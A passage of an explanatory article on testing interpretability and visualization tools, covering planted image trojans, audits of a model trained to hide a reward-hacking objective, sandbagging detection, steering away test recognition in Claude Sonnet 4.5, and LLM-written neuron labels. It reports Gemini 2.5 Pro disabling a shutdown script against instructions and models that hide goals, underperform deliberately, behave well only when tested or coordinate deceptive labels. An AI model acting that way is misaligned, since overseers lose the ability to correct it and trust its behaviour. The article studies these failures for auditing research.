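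The field has a reasonable defence, which Subramonyam and Hullman partly accept. Many of these projects are design studies, in which researchers work closely with a few specialists, build a tool for their problem and report what they learned. Researchers don't usually expect a controlled trial of a first prototype. Trials are also hard to run, because few people understand both the model and its subject matter, and those people have other work. If a tool takes weeks to learn, recruiting even ten participants may be unrealistic.

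The defence works for a paper that claims to show a new way of displaying something. But many of the papers made broader claims, such as that their system demonstrated the value of adding human knowledge to machine learning. Some credited earlier visual tools with "great success". Such claims need a comparison with what experts would do without the tool.

### Most figures show results

Many of these tools show little of what happens inside the model. Wu and colleagues analysed 331 figures from 128 papers presented at the main academic visualisation conferences between 2010 and 2024. About 94% of the papers had at least one figure showing a model's outputs, and almost 70% had a figure meant to evaluate performance. Fewer papers showed a model's structure or its internal state as it runs.

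Papers on those internal subjects were still cited more per year than their numbers would suggest. They became more common after 2017 but have declined in recent years. Wu and colleagues see the decline as a missed opportunity, since the models people most want to understand have become larger and harder to interpret.

The decline may partly reflect where researchers publish. The analysis covers only visualisation conferences, so it leaves out attribution graphs, which Anthropic published itself. The counts are also approximate. The team labelled the figures in 46 of the 128 papers by hand, and language models then labelled those in the other 82. On the hand-labelled papers, the software's labels for which part of the model a figure showed had an F1 score of 0.85. The software also kept at most three figures per paper and favoured overviews, performance results and mechanisms, so the figures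 are not a random sample. Citations measure interest from other researchers, who may never have used the tool to repair a model.

### Planting a flaw in an image network

A developer who repairs a model after looking at a visualization often can't tell whether it identified the right cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a known flaw into a model and checking whether investigators find it. Adebayo and colleagues planted such a flaw with the hospital tag they pasted onto X-rays, but their user study asked people only whether they would recommend a flawed model. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify what triggered the flaw.

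The researchers planted 12 flaws, called trojans, in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each trojan linked a trigger to a wrong label. Four triggers were small pasted patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the look of jaguar fur, and four were everyday objects, so the network might label a photograph containing a fork "cicada". For each patch or style, the researchers altered one training image in 3,000. For each object, they changed only the labels, on about one image in 1,500. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points, but a tester could infer little about the cause from that drop.

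Casper and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on images that already contained a trigger patch, and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's true position. This task was easier than a real audit, where the purpose is to find the trigger and the auditor would rarely have such images. Even so, most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

The researchers also tested nine methods that generate images from scratch to push the network towards the wrong answer, including two they had invented. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, people chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

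No single method brought people's average success above 50%. The combined images gave the best result, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. None of the methods reliably revealed the style triggers.

For two of the techniques, people did worse with images generated for ten internal neurons that strongly supported the wrong class than with images generated for that class's output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest this was because a trigger usually activates a pattern spread over many neurons, while each neuron also responds to many things unrelated to the trigger. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem, but the experiment did not test them.

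The test was in some ways easier than a real audit. Participants picked from eight options, one of which was correct, whereas an auditor has to think of the right hypothesis. Planted associations also tend to be unusually strong, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. But the participants were members of the public who could not run further experiments on the network. Casper and colleagues therefore caution that failure on their test may not be strong evidence against a tool.

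*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used the same 12 trojans and calls this kind of test a "basic sanity check". It reports that the earlier success rate was 49% and that a new entry set a record. The organisers also planted four secret object triggers and invited entrants to find them by any means, which is closer to an auditor's job.

### Finding a hidden objective in a language model

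The best-known test of this kind on a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting mistakes in how training scores its answers) and then to conceal this objective. Four teams of investigators who did not know the objective tried to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

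This shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. It's less clear how much looking inside the model helped. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks sparse autoencoders have been useful for. But Marks and colleagues also used techniques that need no access to activations. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another removes the chat formatting and has the model continue plain text. Either may bring out information that the model has learned to hide when answering as an assistant, so a successful audit doesn't by itself show that interpretability helped.

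Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate. Even if all four had been equally skilled and equipped, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%. Separating the effect of one tool from differences between the teams would take many more teams.

A second set of auditing games gives a reason to look inside models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues studied models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators who could only write prompts and read answers could not identify these models. This doesn't show that internal tools would have worked. Those tools would have to find the sandbagging models without flagging the honest ones.

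Testing on language models with planted flaws may also make tools that inspect a model's internals look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its activations in ways that simple tools can read. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a concentrated trace. Results also depend on how researchers plant the flaw. In *AuditBench*, automated auditors generally did better on models that had learned a behaviour from fictional documents describing it than on models that had learned it from example conversations. A tool tested on only one kind of model could therefore do worse on other kinds than its test results suggest.

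### A real audit that depended on activations

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, is a case where nobody had planted a flaw. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour before release and found that the rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

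A team led by Jack Lindsey, who worked on the attribution graph papers, tried to suppress this recognition. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then showed misaligned behaviour in roughly 8% of cases. An auditor who had read only the model's answers would have reported a much better result.

The 8% figure needs careful interpretation because subtracting a direction can damage a model in other ways. The Google DeepMind team says the main difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing test recognition and not from side effects. One way to check is to subtract random directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

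This is some of the strongest evidence that access to a model's internals can improve an audit, but it offers little support for visual analytics. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. The researchers did not need to visualize what the model was doing or understand most of it.

### Usefulness or full understanding?

Partly because of such cases, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presents the change as a move towards work that researchers can validate on today's models. The team now judges a method by whether it succeeds at a proxy task, which is a concrete task that stands in for a larger goal. For example, researchers preparing to audit future models might try to suppress a current model's recognition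 that it is being tested.

The team changed course because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 reducing the error with which autoencoders reproduce activations using a given number of features. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be or what an analyst could do with the improvement. The team feels it learned much more from specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget something.

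The team still considers sparse autoencoders good at revealing things nobody thought to look for, but recommends building a dataset instead once researchers know what they want to study. This gives feature displays a narrower role than many designers have in mind, but an important one, because faults that nobody suspects are the hardest to find by search.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. While solving mathematics problems, the model received a warning that the computer would shut down before it finished. In what looked like self-preservation, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

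The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model always complied. Written reasoning can be misleading, but here the changed prompt tested the explanation directly. A feature display or an attribution graph would have taken longer and was unnecessary.

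*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post that an OpenAI researcher published in a personal capacity, also in late 2025, makes the opposing case. It compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, where each printout gives a little information and can mislead. A debugger, which shows the whole state of the program, can reveal several false assumptions at once. This fuller view would matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model behaves well either because it is honest or because it expects a test.

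The post also argues that understanding why a safety method works stays useful for longer than knowing that it passed a task, because it gives developers a better chance of predicting whether the method will work on a different kind of model. Developers who have only the task result may not find out that the method has stopped working until it fails.

A reply to the post raises a related worry about training. If developers find a signal that detects deception and then train the model until the signal disappears, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the signal misses. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause and could be harder to evade.

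The ambitious programme has made some progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour. The OpenAI researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons, often simple enough to understand with a day's work. However, they found these circuits in new models trained to have few connections, and they have not yet explained an existing model this way. According to the post, every current technique also scores zero on the strictest available tests of understanding.

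Another reply questions whether full understanding is possible. A large model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Some networks also compensate when a researcher removes a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. If the goal becomes a better but incomplete explanation, it starts to resemble the pragmatic goal.

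Critics worry that the pragmatic approach will crowd out other research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research is expensive and has to compete with simple methods that need no access to the model's internals, so only the work that scores best on the chosen measure survives. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and that part of the field should pursue it, but they think many researchers spend too long on unproductive work. They also recognise that tasks can mislead researchers. Their example is a lie detector that scores well because it catches only models that openly announce their lies.

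The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The Google DeepMind team counts the search for a hidden objective as a legitimate task about understanding, and the ambitious post also calls for measurable tests. Lindsey takes a middle position and uses tasks to validate a finding at the end but not to direct the research. The appropriate standard for a visual tool depends on what is claimed for it. Someone studying how networks work may reasonably publish a picture with no immediate use, but anyone who claims that the picture helps developers or auditors should show that it does.

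### What a convincing trial would need

A convincing trial would compare people who have the visualization tool with equally skilled people who don't. Both groups would get the same model, data and time, and both could write prompts and read outputs. If the group with the tool had more time, any benefit might come from the extra hours spent thinking about the model rather than from the tool.

A third group could use a sham version of the tool, with the same interface but features from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues found that such features can be easy to explain, so participants might not notice anything wrong. If the sham group did as well as the group using the real tool, the benefit would probably come from a tidy interface or a structured routine.

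The trial also needs several kinds of flaws, planted in different ways. It should include some models with no planted flaw, because otherwise an investigator who calls every model deceptive would be right every time. Participants should describe the flaw in their own words, and judges who don't know which tool each participant used should score the answers. If the tool is meant to improve models, participants should repair the flaw, and the researchers should test the repaired model on new data.

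The number of audits depends on how much difference the tool makes. If a share p₁ of investigators find the flaw without the tool and p₂ find it with the tool, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 75% requires 55 audits per group, and detecting one from 50% to 60% requires 385. Most formative studies in the survey had far fewer people, and DECODE had three experts.

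A trial can make better use of scarce experts by having each one audit several models, half with the tool and half without. Ten experts auditing 12 models each would give 60 audits per condition. At two hours per audit, about the length of a DECODE session, the trial would take 240 hours of expert time. Comparing each expert's audits with and without the tool removes much of the effect of differences in skill, although audits by the same expert would not be fully independent. The researchers would also have to vary which models each expert audits with the tool, so that the easy models aren't all in one condition.

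Subramonyam and Hullman's reporting recommendations would make such a trial easier to interpret. They ask researchers to report how long people needed to learn the system, where users became confused or failed, and how the model performed before and after any change. They also want designers to disclose how much effort it took to find the examples they publish. A tool that takes a month of searching to produce one good insight may still be valuable, but readers should know how long the search took.

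The trial would be hard to repeat. As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, human auditing games depend on auditors being available, and people who have learned the answer can't take the same test again. Testing each substantial revision of the tool would therefore require new flawed models or new experts.

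## Can AI systems take over the inspection?

AI systems could ease the shortage of human auditors. A language model can read a page of activating examples in seconds, and engineers can start a fresh copy for every test. Since 2023, researchers have given language models more of this reading, first for single neurons and later for whole attribution graphs. Checking the answers is harder, because the grader is usually another language model.

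### How one model explains another

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They had GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's most capable model, describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. At a minute per neuron, a person would need 5,120 hours for the same job. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the idea as turning language models back on themselves. It has four steps:

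1. Run many texts through the model under study and record one neuron's activation on every token.
2. Give some of the texts, with their activations, to a second model, the explainer. It writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description and a set of texts, without the activations, to a simulator. This is another model, or another copy of the same one, and it predicts the activation on each token.
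4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The closeness of the match is the description's score.

The score is a correlation. If a_t is the neuron's activation on token t, s_t is the prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ_t (a_t − ā)² · Σ_t (s_t − s̄)²]

A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 10. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 10 score 0.99, while predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 score 0.44.

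According to OpenAI's summary of this early work, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations.

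### What a high score can miss

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these explanations differently. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons they counted with scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a large text collection for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fitted the explanation. The researchers then checked the test sentences by hand.

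On average, only 64% of the strings that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

Such a neuron can still get a high score because the score depended on just ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulator will make a mistake only if one of the texts contains "2001". If a fraction q of all texts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

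1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

which is 0.5% if the year appears in one text out of every thousand. Writing new sentences to fit the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did, exposes the mistake almost immediately. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a test with so few texts would miss this error whichever model wrote the explanation.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses these neurons as the explanations suggest. For instance, the model should complete "The year after Y is" with Y + 1. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with its activation from a prompt containing a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence of such effects in the neurons they tested.

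This doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong, because a single neuron may carry only a small part of a concept. In a related experiment, simple classifiers learned to recognise a concept from the activations of 16 neurons. Their average F1 score was 0.73 when the neurons had similar explanations and 0.69 when the neurons were picked at random from a layer. Information about a concept therefore seems to be spread across many neurons, including ones whose labels don't mention it.

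### Annotating a whole graph

Labelling features one at a time leaves a person to work out how they fit together. Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to do this instead. The model first described each feature in a pruned attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B, using five examples that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups based on their descriptions, assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merged, renamed or dropped groups.

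A graph with up to about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents, and one with about 585 features around 60 cents. By comparison, full annotation can take a person one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues, who cite Lindsey and colleagues.

Patel and colleagues compared these groups with the human-made ones in 15 published graphs. They had a language model write a description of each group and take two tests. In the description test, it had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to the group. In the text test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

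| Who made the groups | Description test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |
| Random grouping | 22% | 55% |
| People | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 81% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93% | 83% |

GPT-5 mini clearly beats people only on the description test. On the text test, which uses the original examples, the two are about equal. The description test favors GPT-5 mini because it grouped the features by reading their descriptions, so it's unsurprising that a language model can match its groups to those descriptions. People may have grouped some features by their role in the graph, which a description can easily leave out.

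The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions modelled on the Dallas example. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that GPT-5 mini failed to group, and in the third, pruning had already removed the suitable feature. Suppressing the intermediate groups inside Gemma made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, which is good evidence that the groups affect the answer. But this task is the best known in the field, so the researchers knew what a good annotation looked like when they wrote GPT-5 mini's instructions.

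Instructions of this kind contain assumptions about what is worth finding. For example, GPT-5 mini generally has to dissolve any group whose name describes grammar or a pattern of tokens. This rule removes clutter from a graph about capital cities, but it could remove the explanation from a graph for "The keys on the cabinet", where the model's choice of "are" depends on grammar.

### A thousand graphs, ten for people

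The low cost allows a search that nobody would attempt by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. At a few cents each, this would have cost roughly $30 to $60. Annotating them by hand would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours, at one to two hours each. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the annotated graphs for signs of interesting computation. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read themselves and found two interesting.

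One graph was for the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Many features for rivers and streams were active, although the text never mentions water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest it was planning ahead. A simpler possibility is that "North Fork" often names a river, so river features may help predict "Fork" without any plan for the words after it. In the other graph, about an Academy Award, separate groups of features represented several award categories that could have come next.

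Two out of ten is not clearly better than human selection. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of their hand-picked prompts gave satisfying insight, although "satisfying" and "interesting" are different standards. To measure how much the machine's ratings helped, someone could read its ten recommended graphs mixed with ten chosen at random, without knowing which were which.

The 990 rejected graphs are a bigger uncertainty. GPT-5.4 rated each graph on five criteria, including hidden intermediate steps and parallel routes to an answer. Its instructions illustrated most of the criteria with findings from earlier human work, such as the hidden "Texas" step. Two criteria were more open, covering unexpected mechanisms and anything else of interest, but a filter with these instructions may still be better at finding known patterns than at recognising new ones.

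Reading a random sample of the rejected graphs would give some idea of what the filter misses. If a person read 100 and found nothing interesting, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 30 of the 990 were interesting. This assumes the person would recognise an interesting graph from the machine's annotations.

### Grouping by effects

Two features can have similar descriptions and opposite effects. *ADAG*, by the team that traced circuits through neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, deals with this problem by grouping neurons according to estimates of their causes and effects. For a neuron with activation m, the software computes

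input profile: x_i · ∂m/∂x_i for each earlier token i

output profile: m · ∂L_j/∂m for each likely next token j

where x_i is the list of numbers that represents token i at the input, and L_j is the model's score for next token j. The input profile estimates how much of the activation came from each word, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each possible answer. If two neurons' input profiles have similarity a and their output profiles have similarity b, their overall similarity is 2ab/(a + b), with negative values set to zero. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same word but push towards different answers therefore tend to end up in different groups. A person still chooses the number of groups.

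Language models then write and score a description for each profile. To compare these descriptions with human ones, the researchers used the eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same information given to the model. For input profiles, the expert's descriptions scored 0.78 on average and the model's scored 0.77. For output profiles, the model did better, with 0.81 against 0.65.

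The comparison favoured the model, however, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts at each description. If the scores of those attempts had a standard deviation of 0.05, choosing the best would add about 0.09 to the average. In the output comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the descriptions and had also written the machine's, so its own phrasing may have been easier for it to use than an expert's. The test therefore shows that the model's descriptions are useful to a language model, but not necessarily that a person would prefer them.

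### When the grader shares the mistake

Language models both write the explanations and judge them, which Kim and colleagues call a self-referential loop. More elaborate systems let a model test and revise its hypotheses, but a language model still makes the final judgment.

An answer can score highly and still be useless, as attribution graphs for arithmetic show. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems and had a language model sort the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. About 65% of the names described surface features, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% described the number that the group promoted. Only 12 names, fewer than 1%, described any step in the addition.

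Yet a sample of 20 of these graphs scored 87% on the description test and 70% on the text test. A group labelled "plus sign" may contain features for plus signs, so a grader can match it to the right examples. The score measures whether the group is coherent, not whether it helps to explain the addition. The best-known account of how a language model adds numbers comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the much smaller Gemma may do it differently. The annotations may therefore not be entirely at fault, but the scores would be just as misleading either way.

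Using a different grader doesn't necessarily help. Patel and colleagues repeated their comparison with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as graders. All three graders gave the machine's groups much higher marks than the human groups on the description test. But all three used feature descriptions written by GPT-5 mini, so an error in those descriptions could skew all three sets of marks.

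Using several models helps much less if they make the same errors. Suppose each of three models mislabels 20% of features. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about only 0.8% of features. But if half of each model's errors come from examples that would mislead any reader, all three are wrong about roughly 10%. Adding a fourth or a tenth model would hardly reduce that figure. Giving the models different evidence, such as texts from another collection, would be more useful.

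Errors may also be deliberate. Kim and colleagues cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive feature labels, in which case agreement between models would not show that a label is correct.

### Checking labels by changing the model

The most direct way out of the loop is to change the features and see what happens in the model under study. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) did this 44,596 times. They used a language model only to write four or five short prompts about the concepts in each original prompt. They then used fixed rules to label each feature according to where it was active. A feature that was always most active on "Texas" was labelled "Texas", and one that was active on small words such as "is" and "the" just before "capital" was labelled "say capital".

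A researcher can trace every label to the rule that produced it, which is impossible with a language model's judgement. But the rules need cut-off values, such as how consistently a feature must respond to the same word. Birardi and Paulo adjusted these by hand on a few trial graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on the chosen values. The rules also use a list of English function words, and the method did not transfer cleanly to French.

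To test the labels, they weakened the features labelled for one state, strengthened those labelled for another, and checked whether Gemma-2-2B named the second state's capital. For comparison, they did the same with random features, using the same number in each layer. In both cases, they tried several combinations of features and strengths and kept the best result.

| Question | Labelled features | Random features |
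|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels clearly contain causal information, though they are much more useful for some subjects than others. It is unclear whether the weaker results come from the labels, the graphs or the features themselves. For the capitals, Birardi and Paulo also had one human-annotated graph, the Dallas one, so they compared the automatic and human groups by trying to make the model say "Austin" in place of each of the other 49 capitals. The automatic groups succeeded in 40 cases and the human groups in 38. One human graph is not enough to show which is better, but the automatic groups were not obviously worse.

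The random features also show why the choice of intervention matters. In three of the four subjects, they suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. An experimenter who checked only whether the original answer disappeared might have concluded that the random features were meaningful. Checking for a specific new answer is a stricter test, because features are much less likely to produce one by accident.

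Interventions can also catch a plausible label that predicts the wrong effect. *ADAG* studied a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous advice about leftover pills. The study sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups, then switched groups off or doubled their strength and generated 50 replies each time. Without any change, 28% of the replies were harmful.

| Machine's label for the group | Harmful replies, switched off | Harmful replies, doubled |
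|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Harmful advice becomes much more common when the "pills safety redirect" group is switched off, as its name suggests. But it disappeared when "medication safety deflection" was switched off, although that label implies it should have become more common. Its rate doubled when "unsafe pill advice framing" was switched off, although that label implies it should have fallen. A developer who relied on those two labels to make the model safer could have made the wrong change. The researchers also suspect that the "urgent medication reminders" group has more to do with following instructions in general.

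Even here, a language model decided which replies were harmful. An earlier study reported a rate of 5.5% for the unmodified prompt, while the ADAG team got 28% using a different grader and different grading instructions. This gap makes the absolute rates unreliable, but comparisons within the table are safer because the same grader judged every reply. A person could also check 50 short replies in less than an hour, which is far easier than checking thousands of neurons.

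### Answer keys and spot checks

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they already know the right answer, so they don't need a grader's opinion of a label. AuditBench, the set of flawed models from Sheshadri and colleagues, lets AI systems do the auditing as well. These automated auditors could make the trial described earlier much easier to run, because no expert would have to spend a day on the audits.

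However, running one model many times is more like having one auditor try repeatedly than having many different people try. If the model never checks for a certain kind of flaw, repeating the audit won't help. The results also apply only to machine auditors. A well-designed diagram might help a person a great deal without helping a language model at all, so a tool made for people still has to be tested with people, even if automated auditors succeed with it.

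Researchers can also plant errors in the labels. Patel and colleagues' comparison did this with random groups, whose low scores show that the graders can detect a label that has little to do with a group's contents. A harder test would use labels that are nearly right, such as "days of the week" for a feature that responds only to Wednesday. The share of these labels that a grader accepts would indicate how much precision its scores can guarantee.

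Human spot checks are still necessary for errors that nobody thought to plant. They should include labels with high scores, because analysts are most likely to use those without checking them. In DECODE, for instance, most of the features with a reference label of "meaningless" passed on the automatic scores alone. Spot checks should also use a random sample, because a person who reads only the cases that a model marks as doubtful will miss the errors it made with high confidence.

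### Do pictures help a machine?

Most of these pipelines do not use pictures. GPT-5 mini receives a list of feature descriptions, without the layer or position of each feature or the arrows between them. Patel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The arrows show how features affect one another, which is the purpose of an attribution graph. Leaving them out may be one reason the groups for arithmetic were so uninformative, because the steps of a calculation depend on how its parts connect.

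In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) tested whether a picture would improve a model's analysis. Over 12,000 trials, they asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe any patterns in datasets containing clusters, a curve or an outlier. Each prompt contained the numbers alone, a correct scatterplot alone, or the numbers with a correct scatterplot, a misleading scatterplot or a blank image.

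Correct scatterplots helped the models, especially on the harder problems. With four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as accurate with a correct plot as without one, and Claude at least 1.7 times. Blank images did not help with the clusters, so the benefit came from the plot's content. More information was not always better, since on one set of curves Claude succeeded 3.7 times as often with the plot alone as with the plot and the numbers.

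Misleading plots hurt the models' performance the most. In the cluster task, the misleading plot showed one cluster, while the numerical data contained two to five. The models mentioned the mismatch in only 7 of 800 trials. They usually answered "two", which matched neither the plot nor, in most cases, the data. This resembles human over-reliance on explanations, but the models had also been given the correct data. If an automated auditor behaves the same way, an unfaithful heatmap could be worse than none.

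Both models are now old, and they had no tools. A current system could write a short program to count the clusters, which would make the plot less important. Li and colleagues also used scatterplots of simple artificial data, which are much easier to read than an attribution graph.

*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on 53 questions about ordinary charts. The models answered between 80% and 94% of them correctly. They did better than the general public on most questions, though the human results came from an earlier version of the test with different charts. Claude's 80% is probably too low, because the model often explained its answers at length and the scoring software marked some correct ones wrong.

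The models were much less reliable at judging whether a chart was misleading. The researchers gave them 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, along with definitions of the possible flaws, and asked them to list every flaw they found. Dividing the number of wrongly reported flaws by the number of charts gives these averages:

| Model | Wrong reports per misleading chart | Wrong reports per corrected chart |
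|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.82 | 2.19 |

Each model reported about as many false flaws on corrected charts as on misleading ones, so a person would learn little from the number of warnings a model gave. Some of the reports may be defensible, since the most common was that part of a chart was too small, which is a matter of opinion. Instructions that list possible flaws may also encourage a model to find some. Seto and colleagues did not give people the same task, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

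Reading a chart correctly and noticing that it misleads are therefore separate skills, and an auditor needs both. None of the charts showed the inside of a neural network, where a misleading picture may contain no visible mistake. A heatmap that does not depend on the model looks normal, and people discovered the problem by randomising the network's weights. An AI system with access to the model could run the same test instead of judging the heatmap by eye.

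### From activations to sentences

Researchers also train language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words, without using pictures or features. *ADAG* cites two examples of this approach, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) and *Activation Oracles* (2026), as alternatives to building a graph and labelling its parts.

A model that translates activations into text could remove much of the work described so far. An analyst might ask which state the model under study represents and get an answer without searching thousands of features. But a sentence is harder to check than a feature page, which at least shows the examples behind the label. The translating model might also draw on its own knowledge. Given activations that represent Dallas, it might answer "Texas" because it has learned where Dallas is, even if the model under study took a shortcut and never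 represented the state.

Changing the activations would help to separate these cases. A researcher could replace the features for Texas with those for California, as Lindsey and colleagues did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and leave the prompt about Dallas unchanged. If the description still mentions Texas, the translator may be inferring it from the rest of the text. A network with random weights would be another useful control. It can preserve which words are in the prompt, but it has learned no facts about cities and states, so if the translator outputs "Texas", that fact must come from the translator.
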